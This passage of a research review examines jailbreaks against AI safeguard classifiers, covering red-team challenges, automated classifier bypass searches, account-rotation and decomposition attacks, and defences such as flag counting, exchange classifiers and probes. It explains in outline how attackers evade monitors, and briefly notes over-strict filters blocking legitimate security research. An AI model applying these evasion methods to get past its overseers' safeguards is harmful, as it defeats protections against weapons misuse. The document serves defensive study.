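The main worry was universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get past the whole pipeline on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without expertise would need help with many steps of making a weapon and couldn't check the answers, so an attack that works only occasionally would be of little use.

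In the first large test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to that model's. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and that strictness probably explains part of its resistance to jailbreaks.

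Anthropic then tested a more lenient version of the classifiers that used less compute on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

The 4.4% is a rate per prompt, so it isn't comparable to the 71% from the STACK tests, where the attacker had 40 tries at each question. If every try had an independent 4.4% chance, 40 tries would succeed 83% of the time. Real tries are not independent, because a classifier that recognises one version of an attack will often recognise the next. But Anthropic prepared the prompts in advance, so the test did not include an attacker who learned from each blocked try.

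For a week in February 2025, a public challenge let anyone try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another attack borderline, partly because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. The other two participants' methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Successful strategies included disguised wording and role play.

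Four attacks in Anthropic's challenge got answers to all eight questions, though people usually cite only the one that was a universal jailbreak. The 3,700 hours are the participants' combined effort, an average of about 11 hours each, and many of them probably repeated what others had already tried, so the total doesn't measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports 339 participants, but its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the count may leave out people who failed it.

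According to Anthropic, the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retrain them against new attacks. But the short duration favoured the defender. McKenzie and colleagues warn that time-limited tests by human attackers can severely overestimate a system's security.

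Anthropic later spent more than 1,700 hours red-teaming (deliberately trying to break) a successor with a much lower refusal rate. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that produced eight useful but less detailed answers would still count as a failure under this standard.

### Attacks on later commercial models

McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their safeguards one component at a time.

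*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), by a team mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes successful attacks on the Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier that guarded GPT-5, both as deployed in November 2025. The team used automated search to defeat the classifiers and a separate jailbreak, found by people, to get past the main models' refusals. Both tests concerned biological misuse.

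This staged attack used only one piece of feedback per query, which was whether the classifier had flagged it. Hiding the classifier's scores was therefore not enough to prevent an automated attack on these two systems.

Davies and colleagues measured success by the share of specific technical details that an answer contained. Without the attack, the average was 0% on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. The attack raised it to 25.5% against Anthropic's classifiers, and to 68% when the researchers added simple techniques such as asking again. Against GPT-5's input classifier, the average was 75.6%. The best score within 50 queries per question averaged 80.4% for Anthropic with the added techniques and 94.3% for OpenAI. The researchers tested the attacks on questions that they had not used in the search, so the bypasses were universal in that an attacker could reuse them on new questions.

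The averages cover only requests that produced some output, so an attacker who sent one request at random would do worse on average if any produced none. The researchers matched their questions to each company's policies, so the questions differed somewhat, and the percentages don't show that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's. The OpenAI result is for the input classifier and doesn't show how well the attack would work against all the other checks around GPT-5.

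### What an ordinary attacker would face

The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, which is probably the most important difference from a real attack. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's, each more than twice the number of interactions in the whole public challenge. The classifiers flagged many of these queries, and Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags would get a standard account banned.

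Money would be a smaller obstacle. Querying Anthropic's system cost $330, or about 0.05 cents per query, and querying OpenAI's cost $210, or about 0.025 cents per query. These sums exclude the researchers' time, and the method took months to develop. Anthropic told the team that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme. But the company's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers, who have less time and can afford fewer queries.

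The team withheld the attack strings, the code and many details of the method. To check whether this was enough, they watched experienced research engineers try to reproduce the attack from the public paper, and concluded that it would take substantial further research. This protects against people who start from the paper, but not against someone who obtains a finished bypass, because they wouldn't have to repeat the months of development and hundreds of thousands of queries it took to find. A leaked bypass would remain useful until the company noticed it and changed the classifier.

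The study also leaves two technical questions open. Davies and colleagues did not automate the search for a way past the main model. They relied on people having routinely found one, which may become harder as models get better at refusing. They also did not test classifiers whose decisions on the same text vary a lot, which would make the feedback less reliable.

### What the developers changed

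On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described earlier repairs that followed tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that misleading text in a request could get past the company's early classifiers, and that the company patched this weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that hid a harmful exchange by encoding it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, not just this one. It also improved its detection of ciphers and of harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces. At the time of the post, it was still working on its response to a universal jailbreak that the testers had produced by automatically refining a weaker one.

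The testers had far more access than a customer. Anthropic gave them classifier scores, details of the safeguard design and early versions of the defences. It also gave them models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. An outside attacker would have to build a substitute pipeline to work this way. Failures found under these conditions show that a weakness exists, but they are poor evidence of how soon an outsider would find it.

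OpenAI gave AISI similar help, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May 2025, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks against the biological misuse safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, switched off selected safeguards so they could test the parts separately, and disabled account bans. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further.

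Some of the faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. An attacker who finds such a gap does not need to fool the classifier. A similar implementation error in Anthropic's first bug bounty let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would miss both kinds of fault.

CAISI also combined separate weaknesses in its work on ChatGPT Agent, though it targeted the product's security rather than its refusals. The testers found two flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one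 business day.

OpenAI's post reports AISI's view that the safeguards against biological misuse became substantially stronger during the collaboration. By the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the attacker was developing it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which appeared about two months after the post, fits this description. It beat the repaired classifiers, but it took months of expert work and hundreds of thousands of queries.

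Neither company's post gives success rates for the same attacks before and after the repairs, so the claim of improvement depends on the judgement of the companies and the testers, who had worked closely together. AISI does have some independence as a government body, and it has kept publishing successful attacks. Davies and colleagues told both companies about Boundary Point Jailbreaking at least six weeks before publication. Both companies replicated the attack with AISI and were working on countermeasures when the paper came out.

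### Models in use in late 2026

The safeguards on commercial models now differ widely in strength. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Withstanding such a test doesn't mean that a model is unbreakable. The queries for Boundary Point Jailbreaking also cost around $300 or less, but the attack took months to develop and relied on accounts that would not be banned.

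FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. If the standard is good, companies with weak safeguards could improve them a great deal without waiting for new research.

OpenAI has since released stronger models. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read a model's internal activity and, according to OpenAI, improved that system's coverage of universal jailbreaks found by intensive automated attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it concentrated more on the main model's own refusals. In its safety overview, OpenAI cites internal and external testing and calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests is for the main model only, not the whole pipeline.

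OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both models. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse, but Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated. The company also restricted the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

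Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its tighter default restrictions hinder some legitimate research into software vulnerabilities. The company also found the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work, although they are better at hacking. A safeguard layer that tests well in one model can therefore be weaker in its successor, so test results for one release are only a rough guide to the next.

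External evaluations of a model don't always test its safeguards. AISI and the security firm Irregular both evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability. Irregular found that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems but could not break into a fully protected target. Such results help a developer decide how strong the classifiers need to be, but they don't measure how often someone could get past the classifiers and use those abilities.

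In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The system scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*: how much ability it gives the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion counts most. A jailbreak gets the top score on it if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, so a bypass that badly damages the model's answers should score lower.

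Separate scores for discovery and use would suit attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which are very hard to develop but could be easy to use once someone has a finished bypass. The scoring system is a draft, open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

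## Monitoring across requests and other defences

A finished bypass is hard for a classifier to detect, but the search for one is much easier to detect because the attacker has to send a great many requests and the classifiers block many of them. Davies and colleagues conclude that checking each exchange separately is unlikely to stop attacks like theirs. They recommend that providers also look for patterns across many requests, which they call batch-level monitoring.

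### Counting blocked requests

The search against Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers flagged half of them and that the provider closed an account after 20 flags. The search would produce 330,000 flags, and the attacker would need 330,000 / 20 = 16,500 accounts, each of which would last for about 40 queries. In general,

accounts needed = queries × share flagged / flags allowed per account.

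The queries cost $330. If opening each account cost even one dollar, the accounts would cost 50 times as much as the queries. Closing accounts after five flags would raise the number of accounts needed to 66,000.

A staged attack relies on failed attempts having almost no consequences. A provider can change that by counting flags and closing the attacker's accounts. This works even if the provider never recognises the final request, but it must close the accounts before the search succeeds, and an automated search can run quickly. Under OpenAI's policy for GPT-5, an organisation usually loses access only after its high-risk requests have continued for more than seven days, which could be too late.

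Most users would never notice a limit of 20 flags. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest published system, an average user would reach it after 40,000 requests. But a security researcher whose requests trigger the classifiers 5% of the time would reach it after 400. A company whose customers all share one account could lose access because of a single customer. A provider can reduce this harm by having a person review each account before closing it, though the review gives an attacker more time.

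No published test seems to have measured how many accounts a staged attacker would lose to bans. The accounts in the real search were exempt.

Counting flags also depends on the classifiers flagging the failed attempts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up harmfulness scores over a conversation and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The method relies on scores rising once an attack begins. Of 6,000 monitored conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor missed 2,220 of these. It raised an alarm slightly less often in the jailbroken conversations (about 12%) than in the others (about 15%). Adding up the scores doesn't help if an attack keeps the score of each message low.

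### Substitutes and unlinked accounts

An attacker who develops the bypasses on a substitute pipeline avoids most of the flags. The transferred attack of McKenzie and colleagues used 40 queries per question. If the target flagged half of them, the attacker would lose one account per question under the 20-flag rule, so ten questions would take ten accounts instead of 16,500.

This leaves out the queries needed to choose bypasses that transfer. Running 40 queries on each of the 100 possible pairs in the STACK tests would take 4,000 queries and, at the same flag rate, 100 accounts. An organised group could still manage that easily. Someone who obtained a finished bypass from another attacker might trigger almost no flags.

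The protection also depends on how hard it is to open a new account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences that track each user's past queries and block a user once the evidence of misuse is strong enough. These defences assume that each user keeps the same account, but attackers may rotate accounts, as the paper notes.

Some organisations can open as many accounts as the invented example requires. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. A limit that forces an attacker to use 16,500 accounts would therefore stop most individuals but not necessarily a well-funded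 group. The comparison isn't exact, because the requests in these campaigns could look harmless one at a time, and the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, whereas an account in the invented search would last for 40.

Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised timing. Such links would make a flag limit much stricter. If the provider could sort an attacker's accounts into groups of 100 and close a whole group after 20 flags, the search would need 16,500 groups, or 1.65 million accounts.

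Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attacks on a provider that can't make such links. Their attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable, sends them from separate accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. They prove that a provider with only the requests and the visible account information can't distinguish this attacker from several unrelated users who happen to ask the same things, because it observes the same data in both cases.

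They then tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. An attacker who learned from seeing which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan.

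These results don't carry over directly to staged attacks. The split-up requests are acceptable individually, so they need not trigger any flags, while a staged search triggers many. Even if the provider can't link the accounts, it can notice a sudden rise in flags across the service and investigate what the blocked requests have in common. But a per-account limit still fails if the attacker can start again with a clean account.

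Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities more reliably or imposing a cost for creating new ones. Either would also burden ordinary users. Identity checks require people to hand over personal information and exclude those who can't or won't. Stricter limits for new accounts are less intrusive, but they affect every genuine newcomer. Sun and colleagues found that treating unfamiliar accounts with more suspicion can work against an attacker who doesn't retry, provided that legitimate users of the same capability mostly have established accounts. The advantage disappears once the attacker can retry and learn from the decisions.

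### How an exchange classifier works

Monitoring makes the search for a bypass take more effort, while an exchange classifier is meant to make a bypass harder to find in the first place. Cunningham and colleagues built one that scores the request before the main model answers, then scores it again together with the answer so far after each batch of tokens. The pipeline stops as soon as a score crosses the threshold.

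The classifier stores its work on the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole exchange for every batch. The researchers also found that their ordinary input classifier worked well without special training when they gave it the answer too.

Reading the request and the answer together removes the assumption that the output check never sees the instructions for disguising an answer.

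The disadvantage of an exchange classifier is that the attacker writes part of the text it reads when checking the answer, so one bypass may work on both the input check and the output check. McKenzie and colleagues left exchange classifiers out of their pipelines for this reason.

In the invented example from earlier, the separate classifiers let through one version in 100 and one in 20, so a staged attacker needs about 120 tries to get past both and another 50 for the main model, or 170 in total. Suppose an exchange classifier replaces both. If any bypass that gets the request through also works once the answer arrives, the classifier lets through one version in 100 and the total falls to 150. If passing the first check doesn't make the later ones easier to pass, only one version in 2,000 gets through and the total rises to 2,050. That higher figure assumes the attacker can't tell an early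 block from a late one. An attacker who can could work on the two checks in turn, which would bring the total back to about 170.

A pipeline could also combine an exchange classifier with an output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option, but they tested the simpler design. The attacker would then have to get past one classifier that has the context and another that does not receive the request. The combined pipeline would cost more to run, and the two classifiers would have to share the limit on wrongly blocked requests.

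### Results of the red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the first.

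| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found high-risk attacks about half as often per attempt against the single exchange classifier as against the separate classifiers. But the counts are small, and if the two systems were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still do this well by chance about a quarter of the time. Testers found eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts against the three newer systems combined. A rate that low would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if those systems were no harder to break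 than the separate classifiers. Even this calculation assumes the attacks are independent, but testers often build on their own earlier finds.

The times that testers reported also suggest that the single exchange classifier was harder to defeat. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

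Context may not explain all of the improvement. The older system used a smaller model to check answers, whereas the exchange classifier used the same larger model for requests and answers, so some of the gain could come from a better classifier. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference. The researchers changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions for the last two systems.

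No tester in the programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A universal jailbreak may therefore exist even if a bounty programme doesn't find one.

The change benefited ordinary users because all three newer systems refused less production traffic than the separate classifiers. The last two also cost much less to run.

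### Probes and combined scores

The last system saves computation by using a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the main model's internal activity. The main model produces this activity anyway while writing an answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

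When the probe passes a suspicious exchange to the exchange classifier, the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the combination let through fewer attacks than either alone, but the recorded attacks could not adapt to the new system. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so its mistakes would probably affect researchers more than other users.

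For flagged exchanges, combining the probe and classifier scores lets a low score from one offset a high score from the other. Suppose the system blocks anything above 0, the probe gives −2 and the classifier gives 2. The final score is −0.2, so the answer passes even though the classifier alone would have blocked it. If the probe's score is low enough, the classifier never examines the exchange, so an attacker who could reliably mislead the probe would not have to mislead the classifier.

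The probe may be difficult to mislead because it reads the main model's internal activity, which customers can't see, so an attacker would struggle to build a close substitute. Davies and colleagues report that Anthropic's preliminary analysis found that probes may resist Boundary Point Jailbreaking better than classifiers that read text. But McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers disguised a model's internal activity to get past this kind of monitor.

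No one has published a test of the probe system against an automated attack designed for it. Its testers made less than a third as many attempts as the single automated search against Anthropic's classifiers. That search took place in November 2025, before the month-long trial of the probe system on production traffic, so it probably ran against an earlier version.

Anthropic's preliminary analysis also suggests choosing at random between two similarly trained classifiers for each request. The same text would then not always get the same verdict, so an attacker couldn't be sure whether a change improved the bypass or the request went to the other classifier. But random choice can help someone who already has a bypass for one of the two. That person would get through half the time on one try and three-quarters of the time within two tries. Ordinary users would also find that the same harmless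 request sometimes fails and sometimes works, which is confusing but gives them a reason to retry.

### Keeping classifiers private

Attacks developed on a substitute work best when the substitute behaves like the target. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to release their classifiers, or close relatives of them, as open-weight models or as moderation services that anyone can query. They also recommend training classifiers on private data or starting from a model that isn't public. These measures are meant to keep attackers from practising on something similar to the target.

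Anthropic's exchange classifiers fit much of this advice. The company fine-tuned them from its Claude Haiku models, whose weights it doesn't publish, on synthetic data it generated itself. Customers can query ordinary Haiku models but can't examine the models' internal workings or query the classifiers separately.

Secrecy is a limited defence. The transferred attack in the STACK tests had a 33% success rate even though the substitute differed from the target. Neither was trained on private data, so the test doesn't show how much such data would have helped the defender. An attacker may also learn from the target itself. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports approximating the guards of three commercial systems from their decisions, for less than $85 each in query costs.

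Secrecy harms other developers and researchers most. Small companies rely on open guard models and free moderation services because they can't afford to build their own, and outsiders can't easily check a classifier they have no access to. A large developer could reduce this harm by releasing a classifier for general use and training a separate one, on different data, for its most dangerous subjects.

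### Bug bounties and patches

A universal bypass is worth a search across many accounts because the attacker can keep using it. Fast patching limits that reuse. Suppose a company patches each bypass after three days, and every replacement takes another search with 16,500 accounts. A month of continuous use would take ten searches and 165,000 accounts. If the patch blocked only the exact text of the old bypass, the attacker might need just a few changes and far fewer accounts. Training classifiers on successful attacks may help them detect new ones of the same kind, and the preliminary tests that Davies and colleagues describe are encouraging on this point.

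Through bug bounties, companies pay people to find bypasses and report them privately so that the companies can patch them, as software companies have long done for security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI consider such programmes a potentially useful way to reduce the risk. The two bodies have also suggested principles for running them, according to the trade publication Professional Security.

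Channels for reporting vulnerabilities are still patchy. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) states that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

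Even the existing programmes may be too slow or too closed. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to apply and to sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. A researcher who finds a bypass that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the others. The companies grade the reports themselves and don't guarantee a fix by any particular date. Gleave leads FAR.AI and is one of the STACK researchers, so both writers have reported jailbreaks and have an interest in better terms for doing so.

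Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, which may deter the people most able to carry out a long staged search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected company at once and publish how long fixes take.

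Google has objected that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, because a flaw in one classifier may be quick to repair while classifiers' general vulnerability to automated search is not. Davies and colleagues think their attack exploits that general vulnerability, and they don't expect a single patch to end it.

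Patches cause ordinary users few problems if the company checks each new classifier for false positives before release. A rushed repair could block harmless requests that resemble the attack, particularly in security and biology. Companies rarely publish data on repair times, which would show how long a reported bypass stays useful. They also can't learn from a bounty how many bypasses people keep to themselves or sell.
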